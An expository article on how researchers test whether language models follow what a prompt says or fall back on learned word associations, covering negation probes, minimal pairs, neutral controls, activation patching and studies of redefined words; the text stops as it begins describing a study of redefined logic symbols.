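# Context and Learned Word Associations in Language Models: Testing Whether a Model Registers What a Text Says

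## What does it mean for a model to register its context?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on billions of words of ordinary writing, from which it learns which words tend to go together, such as "nurse" with "she", "doctor" with "hospital", and "Colosseum" with "Rome". A prompt can contradict these associations by introducing a nurse named Daniel, giving "doctor" a new meaning for the length of one document, or forbidding a stereotype. The model may then follow the prompt, or it may produce the familiar word anyway. Often the prompt and the learned association favour the same word, so the answer alone doesn't show which of them produced it. Telling them apart requires a little probability theory and a rough understanding of how the models work.

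### From a prompt to a probability

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Those words are the context, meaning everything in the prompt that the model can use when it produces its answer, including any instructions an operator places before the user's text. Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but most English tokens correspond roughly to whole words.

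The model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one word, usually by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the calculation for the next word.

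Many of these probabilities are tiny, so researchers prefer to work with their logarithms. A log-probability is 0 for a certainty and grows more negative as a word becomes less likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit, equal to about 0.69 nats. Subtracting one log-probability from another gives the logarithm of the odds between two words:

log P(a) − log P(b) = log [P(a) / P(b)]

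A gap of 0.7 nats in log probability means odds of about two to one, 2.3 nats about ten to one, and 4.6 nats about a hundred to one. In the textbook's example, "all" leads "the" by 0.3 nats, or roughly 1.35 to one. The gap between their logits is also 0.3, because softmax divides both words' exponentiated logits by the same sum, which cancels. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) uses a gap of this kind to score answers about redefined words. This measure is finer than a count of right answers, which is the same whether the model favours the right word by ten to one or by a thousand to one.

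### How training shapes the answer

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it calculates, so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn in this way that peonies are flowers and that the square root of 4 is 2. Another of their examples is a link between professors and male pronouns, learned from enough sentences that begin "The professor said that he". This link is a learned association, a tendency acquired in training to make one word more likely when another is present.

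Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions in it. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore train the model further, first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The resulting aligned model follows instructions and avoids harmful output more often. Where both versions are available, researchers can run the same prompts through each to see what the later training changed.

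Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps become part of the context. Once a model has written "the nurse is Daniel, so the pronoun should be *he*", it predicts its final answer from the original prompt plus that sentence, which is easier than predicting it from the prompt alone. A test with reasoning mode on therefore measures something different from a test that requires an immediate answer.

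### Counting words that go together

The simplest way to describe habits of word use is to count how often words appear near each other in a body of text. These counts are called co-occurrence statistics. Raw counts mislead because common words often appear near each other by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would if they occurred independently.

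Suppose that in 1,000 sentences "nurse" occurs in 40, "she" in 200, and both in 24. "She" appears in a fifth of all the sentences, so by chance it would appear in a fifth of the 40 nurse sentences, which is 8. The real figure is 24, three times as many. PMI expresses that ratio as a logarithm:

PMI(nurse, she) = log₂ [0.024 / (0.04 × 0.2)] = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits

The correction can reverse the ranking that raw counts give. *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, an appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, includes a small table of counts from Wikipedia in which "information" and "data" occur together 3,982 times, and "cherry" and "pie" only 442 times. Yet the first pair scores 0.09 bits and the second 4.38, because "information" and "data" are so frequent in the table that nearly all their co-occurrences would be expected by chance. The measure also exaggerates links between rare words. Two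 words that each occur only once in 1,000 sentences score almost 10 bits if they happen to occur in the same sentence.

PMI measures how strongly words are associated in a body of text, which can differ from the association a model learns. A model trained on text in which "nurse" and "she" often appear together will tend to link them, but the strength of the link also depends on everything else in training, so researchers have to measure it in the model itself.

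### A nurse named Daniel

Take the text "The nurse on the ward was Daniel. The nurse was tired because". Most readers expect "he" to follow. The count for "nurse" and "she" points the other way, and it is the same 1.58 bits here as in any other sentence, since it holds no information about this particular nurse. One could add a second count, for "Daniel" and "he", and let the larger one win. That might well give the right pronoun here, but it breaks down on a slightly longer pair of texts:

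- Daniel was the nurse and Maria was the patient. The nurse was tired because
- Maria was the nurse and Daniel was the patient. The nurse was tired because

The two texts contain exactly the same words, so any score that adds up pair counts without regard to order will be the same for both and favour the same pronoun. To favour "he" in one text and "she" in the other, a computation must use word order, and so connect "the nurse" with one name and not the other.

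Large language models can do this because of their transformer design. Older systems represented each word by a fixed list of numbers, the same in every sentence. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the limitation with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". If "wide" replaces "tired", "it" refers to the road instead of the chicken, but the fixed list for "it" is unchanged. A transformer also starts with a fixed list for each token, but it revises that list through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes how relevant each earlier position in the text is to the current one, converts these scores into weights with softmax, and mixes in information from the earlier positions in those proportions. It does this for every position, so the numbers at the second "nurse" can include information from "Daniel".

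An activation is the set of numbers that a model computes for one word position at one layer. The activation at the last position in the top layer determines the logits for the next word. A prompt changes the context and the activations but not the weights, so any trace of Daniel's job in the model during the conversation has to be in the activations.

Language models learn to use context by training on text. In ordinary writing, a name introduced early often determines a later pronoun. A model that ignores the name gives the actual next word too little probability in such passages, and training adjusts the weights to correct this. "Reading the prompt", in the sense of predicting a pronoun from what the current text has established about a nurse, is therefore as much a learned computation as the "statistics" that raise the probability of "she" wherever "nurse" appears. Whether using context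 this way amounts to understanding is a separate, philosophical dispute.

### Awareness in the working sense

As a working definition, a model is *aware* of something in its context if it represents that thing and its answer depends on the representation. These conditions should be kept separate from any claim that the model has experiences, which the everyday word "awareness" tends to imply.

Dependence means that the answer changes when the relevant part of the context changes. One can test for it from outside the model by swapping Daniel and Maria and comparing the odds of "he" against "she". In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, a 2026 paper, a redefinition in the prompt raised one completion's probability from 0% to 59%, a large dependence. But a change in the answer does not show what the answer depended on. In both texts above, the nurse is also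 the first person named, so a model that only matched the pronoun to the first name would also pass the test.

A model represents a piece of information, here that Daniel is the nurse, if some internal state carries it. Activation patching tests for this by copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see how the answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the first prompt and save its activations, then run the second with one activation overwritten by its saved counterpart, and compare the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". If "Paris" gains, the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The language and type of sentence cannot explain the change, because the prompts share them. If the answer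 does not change, the activation may still have carried the information, since Heimersheim and Nanda show that when two components must both change before the answer does, replacing either one alone has no effect. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, therefore concludes too quickly that an unchanged answer means the information was somewhere else. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out mathematically which interactions of this sort a method misses if it patches one site at a time.

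Whether a model registers its context is a separate question from whether there is anything it feels like to be the model. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey, uses the philosopher Ned Block's 1995 distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of sensations, emotions and thoughts. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, controlling behaviour and verbal report. The survey places awareness close to access consciousness, and cites blindsight, a condition in which people respond to objects that they report not seeing, as evidence that awareness and consciousness are separable, so that one can occur without the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise holds that functional capacities such as metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, can in principle exist without sentience.

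The research collected here concerns dependence and representation. Even if a model met both conditions for every fact in a prompt, whether it has experiences would remain just as uncertain. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which comes much closer to that question, states that its results could arguably count as evidence for a form of access consciousness but do not directly bear on phenomenal consciousness.

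Other researchers use "awareness" more broadly. *AI Awareness* (2025) uses the word for a practical ability, which a system has if it can model its own condition, what it is able to do and the world around it, and can reason about them. It treats that ability as separate from consciousness. *AwarenessBench* (2026) measures awareness as a practical proxy for consciousness, partly because many theorists regard it as a prerequisite. But a prerequisite is a poor proxy, because a system can meet it without being conscious. The working sense is much narrower. It applies to one piece of information in one prompt, and a model that registers Daniel's job in one wording may fail to register it in another.

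## How can a test tell the two apart?

A model that completes "A robin is a" with "bird" is correct, but this doesn't show that it registered the sentence. "Robin" and "bird" often appear together in ordinary writing, so a program that only counted which words occur together would choose the same completion. Adding "not" separates the two explanations, because the learned association still favours "bird" after "A robin is not a", even though the sentence rules it out.

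*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) tested BERT, an early transformer model from Google that fills in a blank in a sentence, on affirmative and negated sentences about 18 nouns. For each sentence, Ettinger compared the probabilities of two completions, such as "bird" and "tree". BERT gave the true completion the higher probability in every affirmative sentence, but gave the false one the higher probability in every negated sentence. BERT would have scored perfectly on a test with only the affirmative sentences.

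The negated sentence is a conflict item because the context supports one answer (the target) and the learned association favours another (the distractor). If the model gives the target a higher probability than the distractor, the context has overridden the association. The association may still have lowered the target's probability, an effect called interference.

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found the same insensitivity across 42,867 negated statements. The larger version of BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "Birds cannot". This may be partly because people rarely write down negative facts, such as that lions don't live in the ocean, as Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Say What You Mean!*. Kassner and Schütze removed this imbalance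 by training BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only 20% of those it had to infer. After further training to label sentences true or false, it labeled all the new ones correctly, so BERT could learn negation, though predicting words had not taught it. Even the larger BERT has only 340 million parameters, and its scores are weak evidence about current models, but researchers still use the test designs.

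### Pairs that differ by a word

A model could pass every conflict item by always avoiding the familiar word. That strategy fails on minimal pairs, which are two prompts that differ in a word or two and have opposite correct answers.

The best-known minimal pairs are Winograd schemas, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, according to *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*. In one of them, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because it's too big, and the program has to say which is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A program that ignores the swapped word gives the same answer both times and gets one of the two right, so it scores 50%.

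Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, wanted the schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large body of text would not help much, so they ruled out items that word association could solve. In one rejected item, women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or, in the other version, carcinogenic. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can match the words and ignore the rest of the sentence. In a subtler case, a racecar zooms by a school bus because "it" was going so fast. A bus can go fast too, but racecars are much more strongly associated with speed, so Levesque and colleagues replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. Amsili and Seminck (2017), in *A Google-Proof Collection of French Winograd Schemas*, turned the rule into a measurement based on mutual information, a relative of PMI. But Levesque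 and colleagues also assumed that nobody had posted the answers on the Web. Language models now train on web text, so success on a published schema is weak evidence that a model registers what the text says.

A pair can also keep every word and change only the order, like the two texts about Daniel and Maria. One of Ettinger's pairs contrasts "which customer the waitress had served" with "which waitress the customer had served". In 86% of such items, the larger BERT gave the final verb a higher probability in the order that suited it. But the difference exceeded 0.01 in only 43% of items, whereas the share of people who choose the verb differs by 0.23 on average between the two orders. Recording probabilities can reveal sensitivity to word order that the model's first choice does not. For the waitress pair, BERT's first choice was "served" in both orders, but the word's probability was 0.6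 higher in the sensible one.

### Neutral controls and prior strength

A minimal pair shows that the answer depends on the context. To measure how much the association hurts performance, researchers add a neutral control, a matched prompt that replaces the strongly associated word with one that lacks the association. In the example of the nurse named Daniel, "guest" could replace "nurse". The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

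| Prompt | Lead of "he" over "she" | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse was tired because | −2.3 nats | ten to one for "she" |
| The nurse on the ward was Daniel. The nurse was tired because | 2.3 nats | ten to one for "he" |
| The guest on the ward was Daniel. The guest was tired because | 4.6 nats | a hundred to one for "he" |

The first row gives the prior strength, which is how strongly the model prefers the distractor when the prompt contains no contrary information. In the second row, the context overrides the association. The third row is the neutral control. The model answers "he" in both the second and third rows, but its preference for "he" is 2.3 nats stronger in the control, and this difference measures the interference. The answer options, here "he" and "she", must be the same in both rows, because changing them could also produce a difference. Wang's study of redefined words uses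 a similar matched control, modelled on the Stroop test of colour words. Prior strength matters when researchers compare items. If the model had started from even odds, the same final lead of 2.3 nats for "he" would mean that Daniel's name had moved the answer only half as far.

Kassner and Schütze's second experiment shows what can go wrong without a control. They put a stray word, which they call a misprime, in front of a question that BERT had answered correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can". A person would ignore the word. If their published logarithms are natural, adding it changed the larger BERT's preference from ten to one for "fly" over "talk" to ten to one for "talk" over "fly". The added context changed the answer without stating anything about birds.

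Kassner and Schütze tested whether any extra word would throw the model off by putting different kinds of misprime before sentences such as "Munich is located in". Some were random ("Dinosaurs?"), some were answers to other questions of the same type ("Somalia?"), and some were words that BERT had already ranked highly for this question ("Prussia?"). In their largest group, 7,034 facts, accuracy fell from 100% by 22 points with random words, 48 with answers to other questions and 60 with the highly ranked words. Most of the fall with highly ranked words therefore depended on which word was added, not just on the presence of an extra word. Putting twenty neutral sentences between the stray word and the question reduced this fall only to 41 points.

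In *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020) made the control stricter by always comparing one extra word with another. They measured the probability of "pilot" in "airplane. I want to become a" and again in "table. I want to become a". Only the first word differs, so any difference in probability comes from "airplane" and "table". They converted each probability to surprisal, its negative logarithm, and subtracted the value for "airplane" from the value for "table". A positive result means that "pilot" was more probable after "airplane".

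They did this for 2,112 sets of words, each in 11 sentences that ranged from uninformative to nearly decisive. They measured how informative a sentence was by the probability of BERT's best completion before they added any extra word. The related word helped BERT most in uninformative sentences, and less as the sentence became more informative. In the most informative sentences it often made BERT's prediction worse. With "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", the larger BERT gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 after the unrelated word "meteorite", but at most about 0.03 after "pork". No single number for the link between "pork" and "bacon" could predict both the help and the harm, so a test has to measure the association's effect in sentences like the ones it uses.

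### What the words can do without the sentence

Another check is to scramble the word order and see whether the model can still predict the missing word. In one of Ettinger's passages, a man complains that he couldn't get the red colour off his face after a woman kissed him, and asks her to stop wearing that ___, where the expected word is "lipstick". The larger BERT's first choice was the expected word in 35% of 34 such passages. When Ettinger scrambled the first sentence of each passage, the figure fell to 17%, averaged over 100 scramblings. The model had therefore used word order, but it was still right about half as often without it. Many of the passages it could still complete contained a word strongly associated with the answer, such as "touchdown" before "football".

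A well-known experiment on people needs the same check. In *When Peanuts Fall in Love* (2006), Nieuwland and Van Berkum recorded electrical activity in the brains of people listening to short Dutch stories. In one story, a smiling peanut dances and sings about a girl he has just met. The N400, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word, is larger when the word is less expected. After the story, "the peanut was in love" produced a smaller N400 than "the peanut was salted", so listeners now expected "in love" more than "salted". Van Berkum (2008) argued that effects like this depend on how a word fits the situation under discussion, and that links between individual words cannot explain them.

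In *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023) tested six Dutch language models on all 60 of the original stories. They presented each final sentence both alone, which measures prior strength, and after its story. When the sentences appeared alone, all six models gave a higher probability to endings like "salted". After the stories, that preference disappeared in four models and reversed in the other two, which were both versions of GPT-2.

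Michaelov and colleagues then tried a much cruder method, based on word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that older systems used to represent words. Related words have similar vectors. They averaged the vectors of all the words before the ending and measured how close each ending was to that average. This method ignores word order and who did what, but two of the three sets of vectors they tried still showed the full reversal. The peanut story contains words such as "smile", "singing" and "crazy", which are close to "in love" whoever they describe. The story's words therefore favour the same ending as its meaning, even though the item seems to set the story against the usual association of peanuts with salt. Michaelov and colleagues don't rule out that people picture an animate peanut. They conclude only that the 2006 result is weaker evidence for this than researchers had believed. A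 sharper item would have the woman sing about her new love while the peanut lies in a bowl. The words before the ending would be nearly the same, but "salted" would now be the fitting end to "the peanut was".

### Three ways to measure an association

Researchers can find out which answer a learned association favours by counting words in the training text, querying the model without the relevant context, or using data from people.

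Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, used the first approach. They counted how often pairs of words appear in the same document in the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection, and tested models trained on it. The largest was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. When asked where Tim Mitchell was born, GPT-J answered London, which appears with his name in 246 documents, rather than the correct answer, Detroit, which appears with it in 19.

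Kang and Choi also built a baseline that always picks the candidate with the highest count. When the candidates were limited to words that correctly answer some question of the same type, it got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J. The baseline uses only the subject of the question, such as Tim Mitchell, and the list of candidates. A score of 60% on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a model has learned more than counts.

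The errors are more informative, because the wrong answer can have a higher count than the right one. This was true of 38% of GPT-J's errors. The share rose from 0% where the right answer had the highest counts to 95% where it had the lowest. Part of this rise is arithmetic, since nearly any wrong answer will have a higher count if the right answer almost never appears with the subject. A higher count for the wrong answer can't explain the other 62% of errors.

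The link between counts and accuracy persisted in larger models, including GPT-4, although Kang and Choi had to use the Pile in place of OpenAI's unpublished training data. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) likewise reports that greater size mainly improved recall of popular facts and barely helped with obscure ones.

Counts also have weaknesses. They require access to the training text, and two words that share a document may be pages apart. The choice of formula matters too. *Lexical Co-occurrence, Statistical Significance, and Word Association* (2010) compared several on benchmark data and found that PMI performed poorly despite its popularity. The most serious problem is that pairs with high counts also tend to be linked by facts stated in the text. Documents that mention both France and Paris often state that Paris is the capital of France, so a model that learned from those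 statements would also do better on pairs with high counts.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) addresses this question by following models through training. The models learned from speech to children, with separate tokens for things in the scene and for spoken words. At successive stages, the researchers measured how much less surprising a word became when the matching thing was in the scene, and compared this gain with how often the two tokens appeared in the same stretch of 512 tokens. The models relied on these counts at first, but their later improvement diverged from them, so the counts described an early stage of learning better than the end result.

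The second method is to measure which word the model prefers without the relevant context. This requires no training text and measures the association in the model being tested. However, no prompt is free of context. Even the wording of "The nurse was tired because" affects the probabilities, and the model could favor "she" partly because that word is common after "because" in general. It is also unclear from the preference alone where it comes from, which might be a word association or a fact the model has learned.

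The third route is to use human data. Misra and colleagues took their word pairs from the Semantic Priming Project, which recorded how much faster 768 people responded to a word after a related one. Psychologists also infer associations from how quickly people sort words, as in the Implicit Association Test, which researchers have adapted to models. These data are independent of the model, but they may not match its associations. Misra and colleagues found that, in an uninformative sentence, synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category affected BERT considerably more than other pairs that prime people. They also had to replace sentences or drop items in which a target word with several senses had the wrong one.

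### Learning a pair of words or learning a fact

A preference for "Paris" after "The capital city of France is" could come from a habit or from a fact. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, separate them with two ratios:

comparison ratio = P("Paris" after "The capital city of France is") / P("London" after the same words)

negation ratio = P("Paris" after "The capital city of France is") / P("Paris" after "The capital city of France is not")

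A model that has learned only that the words go together will have a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1, because "not" makes no difference to it. A model that has learned the fact should have high values for both.

Zhang and colleagues invented facts that no model could have seen before, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. They trained some models on plain statements of each fact in ten wordings, and others on passages that made the link indirectly. For example, a passage might assign different colours to three cities, with green for Copperton, and then state that the capital of Andoria is green. In models trained on the plain statements, the comparison ratio was high and the negation ratio was close to 1. In models trained on the indirect passages, both ratios were high. The two groups also differed in how well they could use the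 facts, as these accuracies for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 3 show.

| Question | Plain statements | Indirect passages |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| The same, as multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

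The gap remained in the 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 35.0% after training on the plain statements and 91.2% after training on the indirect passages on the last type of question, which combines two facts. Part of this difference may arise because the indirect passages also gave the models practice in combining two statements, which that question requires. Such practice explains the negation ratios less easily, since neither the plain statements nor the coloured cities in these examples contain a "not". The experiment also concerns only a few new facts, which the models learned after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pretraining may succeed with common facts because it presents them in so many variations.

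### When the format is at fault

A wrong answer can be as misleading as a right one. A fill-in-the-blank test forces the model to answer even when it has no grounds for an answer, which Kassner and Schütze acknowledge as a key problem with their own setup. Scoring can also count a reasonable answer as a failure. For affirmative sentences such as "A daisy is a", the larger BERT's first choice was the right category for only 44% of nouns, although that category was always among its top five. Every time it missed, it had repeated the noun. "A daisy is a daisy" is true but unhelpful, and it doesn't show that the model lacked the category.

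Unnatural wording is another cause. People seldom have reason to write that a robin is not a tree. Ettinger therefore also used a small set of sentences that someone might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting is not very easy". The larger BERT preferred the true ending in all of the negated sentences in this set, but in none of the stilted ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad". So the failure on robins was partly due to the wording. But natural sentences bring back the original problem, because people often write that quitting isn't easy, and a model may have learned the whole phrase.

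The list of permitted answers also affects test results. Before any further training, Kang and Choi's models recalled more facts when the researchers restricted the candidates to suitable words. Some errors without this restriction therefore came from choosing the wrong kind of word for the blank rather than from missing facts.

Researchers can rule out the format as the cause of a failure by showing that the model succeeds in the same format once the conflict is gone, or that a comparable model succeeds on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice results provide the second kind of evidence. Their model chose the right animal only 58.2% of the time after training on plain statements, but 98.8% of the time after the indirect passages. The questions were the same, so the format cannot account for the difference.

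## Can a definition in the prompt replace a word's usual meaning?

A contract can define "day" as a working day, and a programming manual can define "thread" as a process. Readers use the new meaning while reading that document. A language model given such a definition has two meanings available, one from the prompt and one from its training. Researchers test which one determines the model's answer by writing definitions that conflict with ordinary usage.

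### Redefining pi

An early test of this kind, called Redefine, came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. It was one of 11 winning tasks chosen from 99 submissions and described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). Each item gives a familiar word or symbol a new meaning, then asks a simple question with two possible answers. One item redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The correct answer is 4, and the other option is 3, the first digit of π's usual value. People find the task easy, and crowd workers agreed with the official answer on every item in the sample they checked.

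In every series of models the organisers tested, the smallest model did better than guessing and the largest did worse than the smallest. In more than half of the series, the largest model did no better than guessing. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models learn conventional meanings more firmly and so rely less on the prompt. But the small models may have done well without using the new definitions. A model that has barely learned the digits of π could choose 4 simply because 462 has just appeared in the prompt.

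The same thing happens in computer code. In Python, `len` gives the length of an object and `print` displays a value, so `print(len(x))` displays the length of x. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) tested models on programs whose first line swaps the two names, so that the correct version becomes `len(print(x))`. Large models preferred `print(len(x))`, which was now wrong.

A trend found in smaller models doesn't always continue in larger ones. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested four sizes of Google's PaLM model on the contest's tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, accuracy fell with size at first and then rose again. Redefine did not show this pattern, but its results depended heavily on the prompt.

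| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition and question only | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| One solved example first | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| One solved example with written reasoning | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

A single solved example raised the largest model's accuracy by 25 percentage points, so the model could use many of the definitions it had failed to apply without the example. The written reasoning added less than the table suggests. Wei and colleagues used the same example throughout the last row but varied it in the row above. With the fixed example and no reasoning, the largest model scored 65.3%, so the reasoning added about six points. The last row also rises steadily partly because the small models did badly when they had to write out their steps.

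More recent results are also mixed. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran Redefine on three models with a reasoning mode and varied how long they reasoned. Longer reasoning improved the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, while the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stayed roughly the same. But in *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave new values to physical constants and units of measure, and found that larger models again did worse and were more often confident in wrong answers.

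### New meanings for old words and for invented ones

A model can fail on a redefined word because the word's usual meaning interferes with the one given in the prompt, or because the model is bad at using definitions in general. Tests with invented words can distinguish these explanations, since invented words have no usual meaning to interfere.

*WINODICT* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2023) builds such a test from Winograd schemas. In one, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the model has to say who "they" are. *WINODICT* replaces "feared" with the invented verb "plested" and supplies a definition, roughly "to be scared of". A second version attaches the definition to an existing English word instead. The test uses 180 sentences from the original Winograd collection and 316 from the larger WinoGrande. The table gives the accuracy of the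 largest PaLM model after five solved examples, where guessing would score 50%.

| Key word | Winograd | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| The original word | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| An invented word with a definition | 78.6% | 68.5% |
| A familiar word with a new definition | 75.6% | 60.4% |

Accuracy dropped by 17 points in both collections when the model had to rely on a definition for an invented word. It dropped a further three points on Winograd (about five sentences) and eight on WinoGrande when the defined word was a familiar one. Most of the loss therefore came from the difficulty of using a definition at all. Ten volunteers scored 91.7% and 83.3% with the invented words, so the task was reasonable.

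This test, however, had an unusual layout, with the definition after the sentence. The researchers compared how probable the rest of the text, including the definition, was under each possible reading of "they". They also put the definition first, as a glossary would. Accuracy was lower in that layout, and the extra loss of accuracy with a familiar word changed to about six points on Winograd and two on WinoGrande. The extra loss appeared in both layouts, but its size is uncertain.

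### How strongly the familiar meaning competes

Accuracy also says little about competition when the supplied meaning wins. Wang measured that competition in nats, with a neutral control for every item. In the running example, the prompt states that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and ends with "Using only this glossary, a word related to 'doctor' is". The target is "forest", and the distractor is "hospital". The score for each prompt is the margin between them:

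S = log P(target) − log P(distractor)

The neutral control replaces "doctor" in both places with a word that has only weak associations, such as "class". The two answers stay the same. Wang averages S over six such words and subtracts the score from the conflict prompt:

interference = mean S in the neutral prompts − S in the conflict prompt

If "forest" is a more common word than "hospital", or if the model tends to repeat words from the prompt, this affects both kinds of prompt and largely cancels out. The remaining difference is the effect of using "doctor" instead of a neutral word. The figures below are for the aligned version of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

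| Word that the glossary defines as "forest" | S | Odds of "forest" over "hospital" |
|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 8.03 nats | about 3,000 to one |
| Six neutral words, on average | 16.64 nats | about 17 million to one |

The target, which fits the definition, is more likely than "hospital" in both cases, but the familiar word lowers its margin by 8.61 nats, which divides its odds by about 5,500. The odds are still 3,000 to one in its favor, so the reduction hardly matters here. It would matter for an item with a neutral margin of 5 nats, where the same reduction would make "hospital" more likely.

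Wang tested 11 models on 176 items of four types. The models were base and aligned versions from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each item appeared in four formats, which presented the definition as the rule of a game, a glossary entry, a term in a technical document, or an interpretation for one passage only.

| Type of new meaning | Example and distractor | Items | Mean interference | Added interference per nat of prior strength |
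|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | "doctor" means "forest", not "hospital" | 36 | 3.97 nats | 0.20 nats |
| Another sense or a name | "jaguar" means "car", not "animal" | 30 | 2.66 nats | 0.15 nats |
| Technical | "thread" means "process", not "sewing" | 30 | 2.54 nats | 0.19 nats |
| Opposite | "small" means "big", not "tiny" | 80 | 1.16 nats | 0.03 nats (no clear effect) |

Average interference was positive in all 11 models, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71 nats, enough to divide the target's odds by about 4 to 15. It was also positive in all four formats, largest for the game rule (3.15 nats) and smallest for the technical document (1.75). Models might follow a technical definition more closely than a game rule, but the game prompts also had a different layout, with a separate line for the answer, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

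Further training to follow instructions had no consistent effect on interference. The instruction-trained version showed more interference than the base model in the two pairs with 1.5 or 2 billion parameters, but less in the three pairs with 7 or 9 billion.

If the learned association causes the interference, stronger associations should cause more of it. Wang measured prior strength with a prompt that contained no definition, such as "a word related to doctor is", and recorded how much more likely "hospital" was than "forest". A regression estimated how interference changed with prior strength, controlling for factors including word frequency, prompt format and model size. Across all items, each additional nat of prior strength went with 0.11 nats more interference. This effect is modest, but prior strength varied by more than 20 nats, so the estimated difference in interference between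 the weakest and strongest associations is about 2 nats.

The relationship held for three of the four types but not for opposites, where the estimate was too close to zero to distinguish from chance. A strong preference for "tiny" over "big" as a synonym of "small" did not predict more interference when the prompt redefined "small" as "big". One possible reason is that opposites often appear together in ordinary writing, so "small" may make "big" more likely as well as "tiny". Another is that the prompts used the phrase "a synonym of" for this group and "a word related to" for the others. Wang's data don't show which explanation is right. The evidence that interference comes from the familiar association is therefore much stronger for "doctor" and "jaguar" than for "small".

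Wang's test also compares only two answers that the researcher chose in advance, after a short English prompt. It doesn't show what a model would write freely, or how a much larger model would behave. Because "forest" appears in the prompt, a model can favour it by copying, without working out what else would follow if a doctor were a forest. The neutral prompts allow the same copying, so this doesn't undermine the interference measure. But it is a reason for caution about the odds of 3,000 to one, which don't show that the model could use the new meaning in another sentence. In a separate experiment, copying activations from the neutral prompts restored nearly all of the lost margin, but that experiment covered only opposites and five of the smallest models.

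### Calculating with redefined symbols

Copying helps less when the model has to calculate with the new meaning. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short digital logic problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Some problems redefined a standard symbol or component.

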